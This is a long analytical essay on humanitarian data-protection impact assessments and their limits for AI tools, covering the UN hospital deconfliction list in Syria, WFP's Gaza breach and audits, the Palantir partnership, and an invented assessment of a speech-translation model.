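The laws of war protect hospitals and relief workers, and the system for sharing their locations was meant to help commanders obey those laws. An air force that knows where a hospital is can put it on a no-strike list, and cannot claim ignorance if it bombs the building anyway.

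The forms for fixed sites described buildings, not patients, but they could endanger people just as the aerial pictures in the Red Cross handbook did. Repeated bombing had driven some hospitals in opposition areas into basements and caves, and everyone inside depended on the coordinates staying secret.

In the New York Times article *The U.N. Tried to Save Hospitals in Syria. It Didn't Work* (2019), Hill and Hurst used data from five relief groups to list 182 sites that were supposed to be safe. Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April 2019, all of them hospitals or clinics. They also found errors in the locations groups had submitted, which made it easier to dismiss the system as unreliable. Russia denied bombing hospitals and disputed the information on the list.

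By then António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set up a board of inquiry into a few attacks in north-west Syria on sites that were on the list or that the UN supported. A summary of its findings came out in April 2020. In most of the incidents, the board considered it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies were responsible. It thought armed opposition groups had probably carried out another. The board had no mandate to make findings of legal liability. Human rights groups criticised the summary for not naming Russia.

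These inquiries show that the list often failed to protect hospitals, but it is much harder to show that it helped anyone attack them. The 27 damaged sites are 15% of the 182, but that figure means little without the share of unlisted hospitals damaged in the same area and months. If that share was also 15%, the list probably made no difference, and if it was 30%, the list may have saved some hospitals. The comparison could still mislead if the hospitals nearest the front, which were already in more danger, were the most eager to register.

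The attackers also had other ways of finding hospitals, such as aircraft, informers, intercepted calls and watching where the ambulances went. They had been hitting hospitals since the early years of the war, before the list existed. When strikes are frequent, some will follow a notification by chance, so a strike soon after a notification does not prove that the attackers used the list. Errors in the list could have provided the best evidence, because a bomb on an empty field that the list wrongly gave as a hospital would be hard to explain in any other way. Otherwise, proof would probably have to come from inside an air force, from a target file or a witness.

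Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, said in 2016 that it had stopped telling Syria and Russia the locations of some of the hospitals it supported, because medical staff feared that this would make them targets. In June 2019 Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, told the Security Council that some aid groups felt that giving their coordinates to the warring parties exposed them to attack.

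AI could now do much of the checking that OCHA left out. It could compare a reported hospital with satellite images, geotagged photographs and intercepted calls, continuously and far faster than human analysts. An attacker could then no longer use wrong coordinates as an excuse. The same matching could find a hospital whose staff had decided not to register it.

### What an assessor could have known

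In Gaza, an assessor did not need secret information to see who might want the data. WFP was itself reporting on strikes and on killings of people seeking aid. It also knew about fake copies of the registration page, which can collect the details of anyone who fills them in, so there was reason to think that someone was already trying to get applicants' data.

On 27 April 2026, 17 days before the breach, WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) reported that network security needed major improvement, including better detection of attacks and a unified way of managing vulnerabilities. Nine audits of country offices had found inconsistent data protection, and WFP had removed its regional data protection leads in a 2025 restructuring. WFP's *Annual report of the Independent Oversight Advisory Committee* (2026) found that most unresolved audit actions were at headquarters, in areas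 that included IT security, although it noted significant progress. WFP's auditors had examined the Palestine operation in 2022, but the 2026 findings cover WFP as a whole, and the Inspector General judged that no weakness seriously compromised its overall objectives, so they do not show how the intruders got into the Gaza app.

None of this is an example of misuse being foreseen and prevented. The reports of April 2026 came after some two million people had registered, and they described weak controls rather than a hostile user. The expert's warning also came after deployment and, if the whistleblower is right, did not prevent the breach. Access Now asks what assessments WFP made before it launched the app, and whether the results are public. An assessor considering a hostile army or armed group could have asked why WFP needed the date of each family's last move, and where completed registrations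 should go. WFP would have found it harder to stop collecting each family's neighbourhood, since it has to know where to send food.

Robert Mardini, then director-general of the Red Cross, wrote that it had been "long aware of the danger" of such an attack and had improved its systems in recent years, but he mentioned no particular attacker or route. The flaw that let the attackers in became public in September 2021, and prompt patching would have closed it without anyone having to work out who wanted a list of missing people. An assessment could still have helped by identifying the files that a secret police force would most like to read, which would have given staff a reason to patch the systems around those files first. The planned upgrade exposed the intruders, but only after they had reached the data.

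In Syria, the governments that received hospitals' coordinates included possible attackers. A hospital's staff could know which governments would receive the coordinates before emailing their location, and they knew what had happened to other hospitals. Staff who thought this through and kept their location off the list met all three conditions for a catch: they considered the danger before sharing anything, they could name the air forces and the route by which the coordinates would reach them, and they changed their decision because of it. Nobody can show that this saved a particular hospital, because the attackers had found others without a list. A hospital already in plain view had less to lose by registering, and registering would at least leave a record of who knew its location.

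## What a humanitarian impact assessment asks, applied to an AI tool

The Syrian hospital staff who kept their coordinates off the UN's list had worked out for themselves who would receive the coordinates and what might happen as a result. Aid agencies have a written method for the same reasoning, the impact assessment, and can apply it to an AI tool with few changes. The method works much less well for the company that makes the tool.

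The Red Cross handbook on data protection, whose third edition came out in 2024, gives the fullest account of the steps. The IASC's 2023 guidance adds what agencies in the same country should do together. OCHA has its own Data Responsibility Guidelines for the data its offices manage. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, OCHA revised them in January 2025 to match the IASC's principles and actions and to simplify the templates. An OCHA office therefore works from much the same steps as other agencies.

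### Whether to assess, and where the data goes

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Impact Assessments* (2020) gives five questions for deciding whether a project needs an assessment: whether the law requires one, whether the agency's own rules do, whether staff will handle sensitive data, whether the setting is especially sensitive, and whether the work will be systematic or large in scale. A yes to any of them is enough. The Centre tells staff to judge the setting by considering how valuable the data would be to anyone who wishes to harm the people concerned, and which legal obligations apply, "lawful or unlawful". The odd wording allows an assessor to treat a government's order as a danger.

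The handbook chapter on the method is Marelli's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)*. Under it, the agency first puts together a team that includes staff who know the project and, at least as an adviser, the data protection officer. The team describes the project and then maps how the data will move:

- What kind of data will the agency collect, from whom and why?
- How will staff use it, store it and pass it on?
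- Who will have access to it, and what protects it?
- When will staff delete it?
- Will they aggregate it or strip out names?

In a war, the question about access matters most. A map of the Rohingya registration would show Bangladesh as a recipient. It would show Myanmar only if the assessor also asked whom Bangladesh would give the data to, which the list of questions does not require.

The team then lists threats beside the weaknesses they could exploit. In one of Marelli's examples, looters have repeatedly raided an agency's field offices, so the agency wants to destroy its paper files, or send them to headquarters, and keep the records in the cloud. This would protect the records from looters, but a hosting company would then hold them and might have to hand them over under a court order. A team that reassesses only the threat of looting will record an improvement and miss the new threat.

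### Necessity

Under the necessity test in Marelli's *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, another chapter of the handbook, an agency considers whether it could achieve the same purpose less intrusively, with the smallest possible amount of data. Marelli illustrates the difficulty with a tsunami that leaves thousands of people missing, where the agency must decide whether to ask families for everything they know, including health, genetic data, religion and political views. A relative's DNA can identify a body, but a missing man's political views probably could not, and in some countries a record of them could get his brother arrested.

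Necessity can also differ between recipients. The IASC gives the example of an online map of aid operations with sensitive and harmless layers. The developer sets access separately for each layer, publishing the harmless ones and opening the rest only to trusted partners who need them.

Statistical disclosure control is a halfway option for survey data. Staff estimate how easily somebody could identify a person from the remaining details, such as age, ethnicity and district. They then make the data coarser, for example by replacing exact ages with age brackets, or alter some values at random, and check how useful the data still is. This is harder with speech, because a recording in which nobody could recognise the accent or the story would be of little use to a doctor.

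### Sensitivity classification and information-sharing protocols

Agencies cannot decide in advance which data is sensitive. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* gives the example of medical facilities. Their locations can expose patients and staff to attack in a conflict, but would probably not count as sensitive after a natural disaster, when rescuers would want them. Marelli therefore thinks a fixed set of sensitive categories would be meaningless in aid work. It could miss a simple list of names, and it could include data that privacy law normally forbids processing but that is fairly harmless in the local setting.

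The IASC has agencies write an information-sharing protocol for each country. The protocol includes a sensitivity classification, which ranks each type of data for that country, and recommends a way to share each type. Groups of agencies draft it together, the heads of the main agencies in the country endorse it, and the drafters review it at least once a year. The protocol sets general rules, whereas a data-sharing agreement is a contract between particular parties for a particular set of data.

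Agencies in Syria have such a document, the *Syrian Arab Republic Information Sharing Protocol* (2025), which builds on the IASC's guidance. It dates from April 2025, four months after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. The hospitals were in the same places, but the people who might want to bomb them had changed, so any earlier ranking of how sensitive their coordinates were needed review.

The IASC also tells agencies to consult local authorities on the protocol "as appropriate". That qualification is important where the local authority is a party to the war, because an official who helps to rank the data learns which data the agencies hold and which of it they most want to keep from him.

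### Scoring likelihood and severity

Most assessors score each risk for likelihood and severity. The AI chapter of Marelli's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* gives an unusually explicit method, drawn from human rights impact assessment, which covers every right a system might affect and not only privacy. Assessors give four scores, each from 1 to 4, so they can't choose a middle value.

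Likelihood combines probability (how likely the harm is) with exposure (how much of the population concerned it could reach, from "few or very few" to "almost the entire" population).

| | Probability 1 | Probability 2 | Probability 3 | Probability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposure 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Exposure 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Exposure 4 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

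Severity combines gravity (how serious the harm is) with effort (how hard it is to undo). An annoyance that someone can fix by correcting a form scores 1 for effort, and death scores 4.

| | Gravity 1 | Gravity 2 | Gravity 3 | Gravity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Effort 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Effort 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Effort 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Assessors sort the results into four levels, from low to very high, and combine the two levels into an overall impact for each right. Then they change the design and score it again. The scores come from expert judgement and, according to the chapter, give a range of risk, not a measurement.

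The tables give low likelihood scores to harms that affect few people, which matters in war. They measure exposure as a share of the population, so a harm that is almost certain to befall a handful of people scores only 4 for likelihood, while one that may or may not befall everyone scores 7. An army looking for 30 men among 60,000 refugees poses the first kind of harm. Severity makes up for some of this, but Marelli's chapter on assessments also allows agencies to assume severe harm in armed conflict, and a grave risk of unknown likelihood counts as high. Together, these rules push nearly every risk from an armed party to the top of the scale, where the scores no longer help a team decide what to fix first.

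### Hostile authorities, seizure and a change of government

The texts deal with coercion most directly in the IASC's hypothetical case of the armed faction that wants monthly lists. At checkpoints, the faction's men also demand electronic devices and the passwords to the agencies' information systems. This is worse than the demand for lists, because a password may expose every record in a system, not just those of the people on a list. An agency can prepare by giving drivers phones that have no access to the records.

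The guidance does little to help an agency refuse a lawful order. Legal obligations override the IASC's principles wherever the two conflict, and the IASC does not present the principles as a compliance standard. A charity that receives an order from an interior ministry can cite them, but the ministry does not have to heed them.

Two of the risks that agencies should look for, according to the AI chapter of Marelli's handbook, relate directly to conflict. Authorities or companies may ask an agency for patterns in its data or for information on certain categories of people, and a party to the conflict may obtain and use the results of an AI analysis. The second is easy to overlook because the results can be more dangerous than any of the input data. If the results could be sensitive, the agency should consider building its own system without an outside supplier. If it doubts that a supplier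 will keep the work strictly humanitarian, it should not use that supplier.

A humanitarian impact assessment covers a change of government only indirectly. The Centre for Humanitarian Data advises agencies to schedule regular reassessments from the start and to decide which events, such as a drastic change in context, should trigger an extra one. That suits a front that moves over months, but it is too slow for a collapse like the one in Kabul. An assessor can ask in advance what data the agency could still delete, and from where, on the day the ministry changes hands.

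### The option not to proceed

Every assessment should allow for a decision not to go ahead. The Centre for Humanitarian Data advises agencies to define before they start what would lead them to continue, redesign or cancel the activity, which makes it harder to loosen those criteria once funding has arrived. The handbook's AI chapter includes a "zero option" of not using AI at all, which may be right even where the use would be legal.

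The *Template for a DPIA report* at the back of the handbook requires a team that accepts a risk to explain why it is worth taking and state who will bear it. The second part is uncomfortable because refugees usually bear the risk in aid work.

The newest version of the method is *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools for aid agencies published by the CDAC Network, a UK charity. It puts decision points at every stage of an AI project, including after launch, and calls stopping at any of them "responsible refusal". Affected communities help to set red lines, meaning things the system must never do, and can demand that an agency pause a running system.

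The Centre's note also includes a real assessment of an AI tool. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation unit, used neural networks to map structures in refugee settlements from satellite images. The team found that the analysis could show malicious actors where vulnerable groups were, which in a conflict could lead to persecution or death. In response, it reviewed security and data retention, trained staff and limited what it would publish. This comes close to foreseeing a specific misuse, because the team identified a route to harm and changed the project. But the term "malicious actors" doesn't identify who might misuse the analysis, and the Centre does not record whether the assessment came before the first images or alongside the work.

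### An invented assessment of a speech model

Suppose a government is fighting an armed movement based in its northern hills. About 60,000 people have fled the hills to a government-held town, where a medical charity runs six clinics. Most patients speak only the hill language and most doctors speak only the national one. The clinics have nine interpreters.

A foreign company offers a model that transcribes and translates speech in the hill language. A phone on the doctor's desk would record the patient and send the recording to the company's servers in the capital. The translation would come back within seconds and go into the patient's file. The company keeps recordings for 30 days, and its terms allow it to train its models on them and on any corrections staff make.

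The charity's rules require an assessment, and the sensitivity of the data and the setting would require one even without those rules. The team first maps the data and asks whether the charity needs all of it.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What data, from whom and why? | The voices of 400 patients a day, so that doctors can understand them |
| Where does it go? | To the company's servers in the capital and, as text, into the patient's file |
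| Who has access? | Clinic staff and the company's engineers, and the interior ministry if it serves an order on the company |
| How long does it last? | Recordings for 30 days, so about 12,000 at any time; files for ten years |
| What else does it reveal? | The patient's home valley, from the accent; relatives' names; how somebody came by a bullet wound |
| Is it sensitive here? | Extremely. In peacetime the recordings would be confidential, but they would not get anyone arrested |
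| Would less do? | Yes. Doctors need the translation but not the recording |

The team also talks to patients. Some women say they would rather speak to a machine than to an interpreter who knows their husband's family, a benefit nobody at headquarters had thought of. When hill speakers try the model, "I have not taken the tablets" comes back as "I have taken the tablets". McElhinney and colleagues warn that models can drop negations in languages for which they have had little training data. They advise testing with people who speak the language, because a supplier's benchmarks may not show these errors.

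Before scoring, the team agrees to stop the project if any risk has very high severity, unless it can reduce that risk's likelihood to low. The team counts scores up to 2 as low, 3 to 5 as medium, 6 to 9 as high, and 10 or more as very high. The brackets show probability and exposure for likelihood, and gravity and effort for severity.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood after redesign |
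|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry orders the company to hand over recordings | 5, medium (3, 2) | 12, very high (4, 4) | 2, low (1, 2) |
| Soldiers search a clinic and take the device | 3, medium (3, 1) | 12, very high (4, 4) | 1, low (1, 1) |
| The armed movement captures the town and finds the translations | 3, medium (2, 2) | 12, very high (4, 4) | 1, low (1, 1) |
| A wrong translation leads to wrong treatment | 5, medium (3, 2) | 8, high (3, 3) | 3, medium (3, 1) |
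| The company improves its model with the recordings, and the army buys the model | 12, very high (3, 4) | 12, very high (4, 4) | None from this charity |

The ministry gets a 3 for probability because it demanded admission lists from hospitals the year before. The armed movement gets a 2, since the front hasn't moved for months. But its fighters would be as interested in the patients as the ministry is, because they regard men who fled the hills as deserters.

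The team nearly missed the last risk. Its first draft counted only the patients as the population concerned, and rated the severity 1 because a patient loses little if his voice helps to train a model. Then the protection officer asked who else spoke the language. About two million people in the hills do. The army already intercepts their phone calls but has few people who can understand them, and a better model would make up for that shortage. When the team counted these people too, the risk moved from the bottom of the severity table to the top. McElhinney and colleagues prompt teams to look for people like these, who never use a system and take no part in designing it.

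As planned, the project fails the team's rule on four counts. The company also sells a smaller version of the model that runs offline on a laptop but makes more mistakes, and the team redesigns the project around it. The laptops will save no sound or text, and doctors will write their own notes as before. Interpreters will handle surgery, consent and prescriptions, so the model's mistakes will mostly affect routine conversations. No recordings or corrections will go back to the company. The ministry could still order a clinic to start recording, so the first risk does not fall to 1.

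The charity decides to proceed in two clinics and records its reasons. The patients will bear the remaining risk, which is mostly that a doctor misunderstands them. The team will reassess before installing any new version of the model, if the front moves to within 20 kilometres, or if control of the town or the ministry changes. If the company had refused to supply the offline version, the rule would have stopped the project, and the charity would have spent the money on interpreters.

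If this assessment were real, it would pass all three parts of the test for a catch, because the team did it before the first recording, named the interior ministry and its likely route, and changed the design as a result.

### Data that the assessor never holds

The week the laptops arrive, an army intelligence unit opens an account for the company's cloud version and uploads its intercepted calls, much as an Israeli officer says his military does on Microsoft's cloud. The charity's assessment has no effect on this. The team foresaw that the army might buy the model and made sure the charity would not help improve it, but had no power over the sale.

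Marelli assigns responsibility using the usual legal distinction between a data controller, who decides why and how to process data, and a data processor, who processes it on the controller's behalf. If an aid organisation hires a local charity to deliver food from its lists, the aid organisation is the controller and directs how the charity uses the names. The controller is the party that can answer the assessment's questions, because it knows the purpose. When the army uploads its calls, the army is the controller, so an assessment would depend on answers from the party whose purpose is the problem.

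Suppose the company fills in the charity's map for its cloud service anyway. The data could be any speech from anyone, processed for any purpose a customer has. The company cannot judge whether the data is necessary, because it has no specific purpose to measure the data against. It also cannot rank the data's sensitivity, because that depends on the country, which it has not asked about.

The only question the company can answer well is how long it keeps recordings. If it deletes each recording as soon as it has translated it, the patients of any clinic that uses the service are safer, but so is the army, because the company has nothing left from which it could learn that a customer is translating intercepted calls. Keeping less data from a registration form reduces the danger to the people on it, but when a translation service keeps less data, it also has less chance of noticing who its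 customers are listening to.

### Putting the questions to customers and capabilities

A defender of the method could reply that the company has applied the questions to the wrong subject, and that they are still useful if it asks them about its customers and what its model can do.

| Asked about a dataset | Asked about a customer or a capability |
|---|---|
| What data do we collect, and why? | What could this customer do with the model that it cannot do now? |
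| Who will have access? | Who is behind the account, and who could use it through them? |
| Would less data do? | Could a weaker version serve the customers we want? |
| Is the data sensitive in this country? | Is this capability dangerous for this language, in this country? |
| When do we delete the data? | Can we withdraw access, and how quickly? |
| What if the authority changes? | What if the customer changes hands? |

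The new form works surprisingly well for the hypothetical speech model. The defence ministry is a named customer with a known stock of recordings, so an assessor can describe the hostile user and the route to harm in one line, and the company can refuse the contract or sell only a limited service. The assessor can easily score probability, because armies at war try to understand their enemies' calls, and exposure, because the people at risk are the speakers of one language.

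Other customers are harder to judge. The health ministry needs to talk to patients, but it belongs to the same government as the army. A radio station wants transcripts of everything broadcast in the hill language, and the software would do the same work for an army monitoring its enemy. Somebody who signs up online with a credit card and a new email address gives the company almost no information to assess.

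With customers like these, the company has to fall back on limiting what the tool can do. A doctor needs to translate a live conversation between two people, while an intelligence unit needs to process and search thousands of hours of phone calls. The company could therefore offer only live translation and cap each account at eight hours a day. An army that intercepts 2,000 hours of calls a day would then need 250 accounts. It could open them, but 250 accounts running at the cap in one language are easier to notice than one. These limits would also hurt others who need bulk transcription, such as the radio station and any investigator with hundreds of hours of witness interviews. The charity's question about whether less would do has a clear answer for a single clinic, but here the answer depends on whose needs the company puts first.

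So the reply holds for a narrow tool whose seller knows its buyers. It is weaker for general-purpose AI, where translation is one ability among many. Suppose a developer lists 20 risky tasks, 10 kinds of customer and 30 armed conflicts. Assessing all 6,000 combinations, at an hour each, would take one person more than three years. A large AI company could easily afford that, so the number of uses is a poor excuse for not trying. Two other obstacles are more serious.

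The first is the mosaic effect. An assessor at an aid agency can at least examine the agency's own half of a dangerous match between datasets. The developer of a general-purpose model sees neither half beforehand, because the call logs, intercepted speech and population register all belong to the customer. The company can ask what data a customer holds, but it has to rely on the customer to answer honestly.

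The second is that the answers go out of date without anybody deciding to change them. The charity could make "any new version of the model" a trigger for reassessment because it chose when to install one. McElhinney and colleagues point out that suppliers update models and add features to software agencies already use, and advise agencies to require notice of changes in their contracts. The developer knows about each update but not how a customer in a war zone will use it. With an open-weight model, it has no customers to ask about, so it has to rely on the questions about capability and answer them before release.

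## What audits found about assessments in practice

The invented charity in the hills assessed its speech model because its rules required it and it had staff who could do the work. Under similar guidance that WFP published in 2016, staff should assess privacy risks while designing a programme. WFP's internal auditors later checked how often staff did so. Their reports are among the best evidence of how assessments work in practice, because auditors can read files that agencies do not publish.

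### Nine country offices

The auditors issued *Internal Audit of WFP Cooperating Partners Digital and Data Processing Risks* in August 2023. Cooperating partners are the charities that carry out WFP's programmes. In 2021 WFP had contracts with 977 of them across 65 country offices. They reached 105 million people and routinely handled those people's records.

The auditors sampled nine offices: Ecuador, Malawi, Myanmar, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Sudan, Sudan, Uganda and Yemen. They visited five, reviewed the other four remotely, and tested 16 partners. The audit covered January 2021 to March 2022.

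Four of the nine offices and 26% of the partners had carried out privacy impact assessments. Those partners were mainly international charities, and they had not shared the results with WFP.

The auditors did not say which four offices had done an assessment, though whether an office had done one matters far more in Myanmar than in Ecuador. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the second month of the audit period, and Sudan's did so that October. Sudan's civil war broke out in April 2023, after the auditors had finished their fieldwork but before they issued the report. An office in Khartoum that had done a careful assessment in 2021 would have needed a new one by then.

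Nine offices are also a small sample. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, the result would fit anywhere from roughly 15% to 80% of WFP's offices having done an assessment. The result does rule out nearly all of them having done one.

Whether an office did an assessment depended on its budget and skilled staff, and the decision did not always consider how complex the data processing was. This is a bad way to choose, since an office in a collapsing country may well have the most dangerous data and the fewest people to spare. WFP has since become poorer, and its workforce fell from 22,438 in 2024 to 18,845 by March 2026, with headquarters losing 21% of its posts, according to the summaries on WFP's *Audit Reports* page.

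The tests of the 16 partners show what an assessment would have had to deal with:

| What the auditors looked for | Partners without it |
|---|---|
| Records of what personal data they process | All but one |
| Staff with data protection roles | 80% |
| Encryption of personal data | 66% |
| A full procedure for telling people how their data will be used | About 55% |
| A procedure for data breaches | Half |
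| Security and privacy policies | 40% |

Several partners had lost equipment or had it stolen. They treated this as a loss of property, did not consider what was on the devices, and reported it to the national authorities rather than to WFP. When a government is fighting part of its own population, reporting a stolen laptop to the police, which is sensible in peacetime, may alert the people most interested in finding the device.

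### Recommendations that nobody followed up

The assessments that offices did make identified relevant risks and recommended measures, some of which applied to partners. But the offices did not add these recommendations to their ordinary risk management, and nobody at country, regional or headquarters level checked whether anyone had acted on them. Each office also used its own format and did not share its results, so headquarters could not compare risks in Yemen with those in Uganda, for example.

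The auditors examined due-diligence reports, capacity assessments and performance reviews of partners, and none mentioned a partner's ability to protect data. Three of the nine offices had put stronger data protection terms into their contracts in early 2022, but they had not assessed whether the partners could meet them, and staff who managed the partnerships knew little about the new terms. If a small charity without encryption signs a clause that requires it, the clause will mostly help to settle who was at fault after a breach.

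WFP agreed that its Global Privacy Office would provide standard assessment tools and a way to track recommendations by 31 March 2024. The auditors gave this medium priority. They gave high priority to the unclear responsibility for enforcing the contracts and to the partners' weak security.

### The audits before and after

Earlier audits had raised some of these problems. In 2017, WFP's auditors examined SCOPE, the platform it uses to register people and manage their aid, and concluded that it needed major improvement, according to Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal*. In January 2018, the news agency IRIN (now The New Humanitarian) reported on an audit of WFP's data handling. Dissent's blog summary of the story, *IRIN: Audit exposes UN food agency's poor data-handling* (2018), quoted WFP's reply that it was "working to get ahead of the curve".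 WFP also promised to fix the weaknesses and spend more on systems.

*Internal Audit of Third-Party Access to WFP's Data and Systems* (2020) found that WFP had made significant progress on beneficiary data but still had no comprehensive privacy framework. WFP had approved hiring a data protection officer in July 2019 and was still recruiting during the auditors' fieldwork that autumn. WFP's user directory marked 64 active accounts as belonging to outsiders, but the auditors counted 400 when they compared the directory with personnel records.

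In response, WFP agreed to decide by 31 December 2020 who would carry out impact assessments of agreements that might give outside parties, including the charities that run its programmes, access to its data. The 2023 audit covered a period starting on 1 January 2021, and the auditors found that no one during that period was responsible for making sure staff completed assessments.

The changes WFP did make were mostly structural. It opened the Global Privacy Office in May 2021 and set up governing bodies for personal data in October 2022, and the auditors commended both steps. But the office only advises, so it cannot require a country director to do an assessment, and it does not monitor whether anyone has. A May 2024 WFP audit on information technology suppliers gave a better overall grade, "some improvement needed", but a framework that the auditors had found missing in 2019 was still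 not in place.

In 2022, auditors found that WFP had neither assessed nor reduced the risks of collecting personal data in Palestine because it lacked the technical staff, according to The New Humanitarian's *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*. WFP's Gaza registration app was breached in May 2026. WFP then reopened the app before the end of what it calls an independent investigation, according to *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), a petition by the campaign group Tech for Bad.

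### Palantir and the DOTS platform

Palantir is an American data-analytics company whose largest customers include the US military and intelligence agencies. WFP ran a pilot with it in 2017. In February 2019 the two announced a five-year, $45 million partnership, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*. The partnership was "pro bono", so WFP was receiving a donation. WFP, which was then feeding about 90 million people a year, said the pilot had already saved $30 million. In its announcement, it described uses in supply chains, cash transfers and nutrition.

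The partnership produced DOTS, a platform that combines data from across WFP's systems and runs on Palantir's Foundry software. It now covers most of WFP's logistics.

WFP's deal with Palantir drew immediate objections. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP*, dated 8 February 2019 and signed by 65 organisations and individuals, warned that the deal could seriously undermine the rights of the people WFP helps. Privacy International, one of the signatories, pointed out that Palantir had close ties to a state that was a party to many of the conflicts in which WFP worked.

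WFP replied that Palantir would not have access to data linked to individuals, and has kept to that defence. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs its food security analysis, told a UN committee that "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information" went through the software. The Global Digital Justice Forum's open letter *Drop Palantir* (September 2026) disputes this, citing research by Tech for Bad. WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the main applications used around SCOPE, for "data reconciliation". That does not show that names pass through DOTS, since reconciling can mean comparing two totals, but it is a good reason to ask WFP for a map of the data.

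The defence is also too narrow. According to Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, the platform takes in data on partners, suppliers and transporters, and aggregate data on beneficiaries. In 2019 WFP was buying 3 million tonnes of food a year and delivering 15 billion rations, or about 200 grams a ration. If deliveries to one valley rise from two tonnes a day to four, someone who sees only the tonnage can work out that about 10,000 more people are eating there, assuming each gets one ration a day. The aerial pictures discussed in the Red Cross handbook carry the same danger. Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN's World Food Programme are partnering* made a similar argument about population movements when the deal was new.

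None of this shows that Palantir has passed on any data, and the September letter acknowledges that there is no proof of misuse. But the letter does describe a possible way that harm could occur. A 2020 legal review reportedly flagged contract wording that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". If the contract did allow this, WFP's data could help improve products that Palantir sells to armies, even if no record ever left the system. The invented charity avoided the same risk by refusing to send recordings back to its supplier.

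The 2020 audit covered the period in which WFP signed its deal with Palantir, although it does not name the company. The auditors found that due diligence on outside partners had "mainly focused on reputational risks", with little attention to data. A company could pass such a check without anyone asking which government could obtain the data. WFP's technology staff, who usually joined the review after the fact, told the auditors that donated technology might be able to harvest WFP's information. The auditors also warned that free tools can turn into paid ones that are hard to stop using, as had already happened with some data-visualisation software.

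In August 2025 the auditors returned to the subject in a report that WFP did not release. PassBlue and France 24 obtained it and published the findings on 7 August 2026. The report rated the partnership's problems with privacy and risk management as high priority, which WFP's auditors reserve for risks with potentially major or critical consequences. The auditors wrote that key privacy concerns about DOTS "have not been adequately addressed" and found no clear plan for leaving Palantir.

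WFP renewed the deal anyway, for five years, though sources disagree about when. The September letter dates the renewal to July 2026. Tech for Bad's petition, created on 11 August, cites the journalists as reporting that WFP would sign that month, and *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) also described WFP on 10 August as preparing to renew. By October, Global Digital Justice Forum itself wrote that WFP had "reportedly renewed". On any of these dates, WFP had held the audit for about a year.

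Martin and Tsui's *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism* takes the survival of DOTS as a sign that outside objections cannot stop such partnerships. That may be too gloomy a conclusion from one case. The objections came two years after the pilot, and by 2025 the people who wanted WFP to leave were asking it to replace the system that moves its food while budgets were shrinking. WFP could have left most easily in 2017, when hardly anyone outside was paying attention. It also has a point that nobody has shown any harm, and outsiders can read only the passages of the 2025 audit that opponents chose. WFP could answer them by publishing the rest.

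### Chatbots that nobody assessed

WFP's contract for DOTS gave someone an occasion to ask questions, but there is no such occasion when aid workers open a chatbot on their own phones. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) cites a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, in which 93% had used AI tools and 69% used commercial products such as ChatGPT, almost always on their own initiative. Only 22% worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy.

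People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the first figure may be too high. The figures also do not show how many staff had put other people's records into a chatbot. A child protection case in Victoria, Australia, gives some idea. A caseworker used ChatGPT to draft a report for a children's court, entering names and details of the case. The report contained errors that played down the risk to the child. Investigators found that the caseworker might have used ChatGPT in up to 100 cases over a year, and that nearly 900 employees, 13% of the department, had accessed it without training in the second half of 2023.

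No army wanted the Australian files. But an aid worker who asks a chatbot to summarize for a donor an account of a militia's attack on a village leaves that account on a company's servers, and usually in the phone's chat history. If the driver's phone held such summaries, fighters searching phones at a checkpoint, as in the IASC's scenario, could read them without breaking into an aid agency's database.

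Careful assessment can even make this worse. While the invented charity's team spends weeks assessing its speech model, a doctor can translate a patient's words with a free app the same afternoon. If the agency rejects the official tool, staff still have the free one, which has weaker protections. The assessment should therefore compare the proposed tool with what staff already use, even if the answer is embarrassing.

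Software can also change after an aid agency approves it. Nhando describes how Dropbox, the file-storage company, turned on a setting by default for some paying users in 2023. The setting sent the contents of their files to OpenAI when they used Dropbox's AI features. Dropbox left it off in Canada, the UK and the EU, where privacy law is stricter, so an aid agency's office in Geneva or Nairobi had to find the setting and turn it off itself. Suppliers can take on new customers as well. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, began working with OpenAI in 2024 on tools for children in crisis zones. By early 2026 OpenAI had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. The contract does not show that the children's data is in danger, but a 2024 assessment of OpenAI's military ties would be out of date.

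### Not done, blind to the hostile user, or ignored

An agency can fail to do an assessment, do one that never considers who might want the data, or do a good one and ignore it. These failures need different remedies, and an agency can easily fix one and think it has fixed them all.

Five of the nine WFP offices had not done an assessment, and as far as anyone can tell, neither had most staff who use chatbots. Funding helps, as does a rule that no programme may start without an assessment. UNHCR broke its own such rule in Bangladesh, so someone also needs the authority to delay sign-off until the assessment is done.

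An assessment that overlooks a threat is harder to spot than a missing one because the paperwork looks complete. UNHCR's risk reviews in Bangladesh seem not to have treated Myanmar as hostile, and WFP's due diligence on its partners concentrated on reputation. In both cases trained people worked on the wrong question. More staff would not have helped much unless one of them had asked who in the war would want the data. That question is easy to add to a form, but an honest answer may be awkward when the most likely suspect is the host government or a donor.

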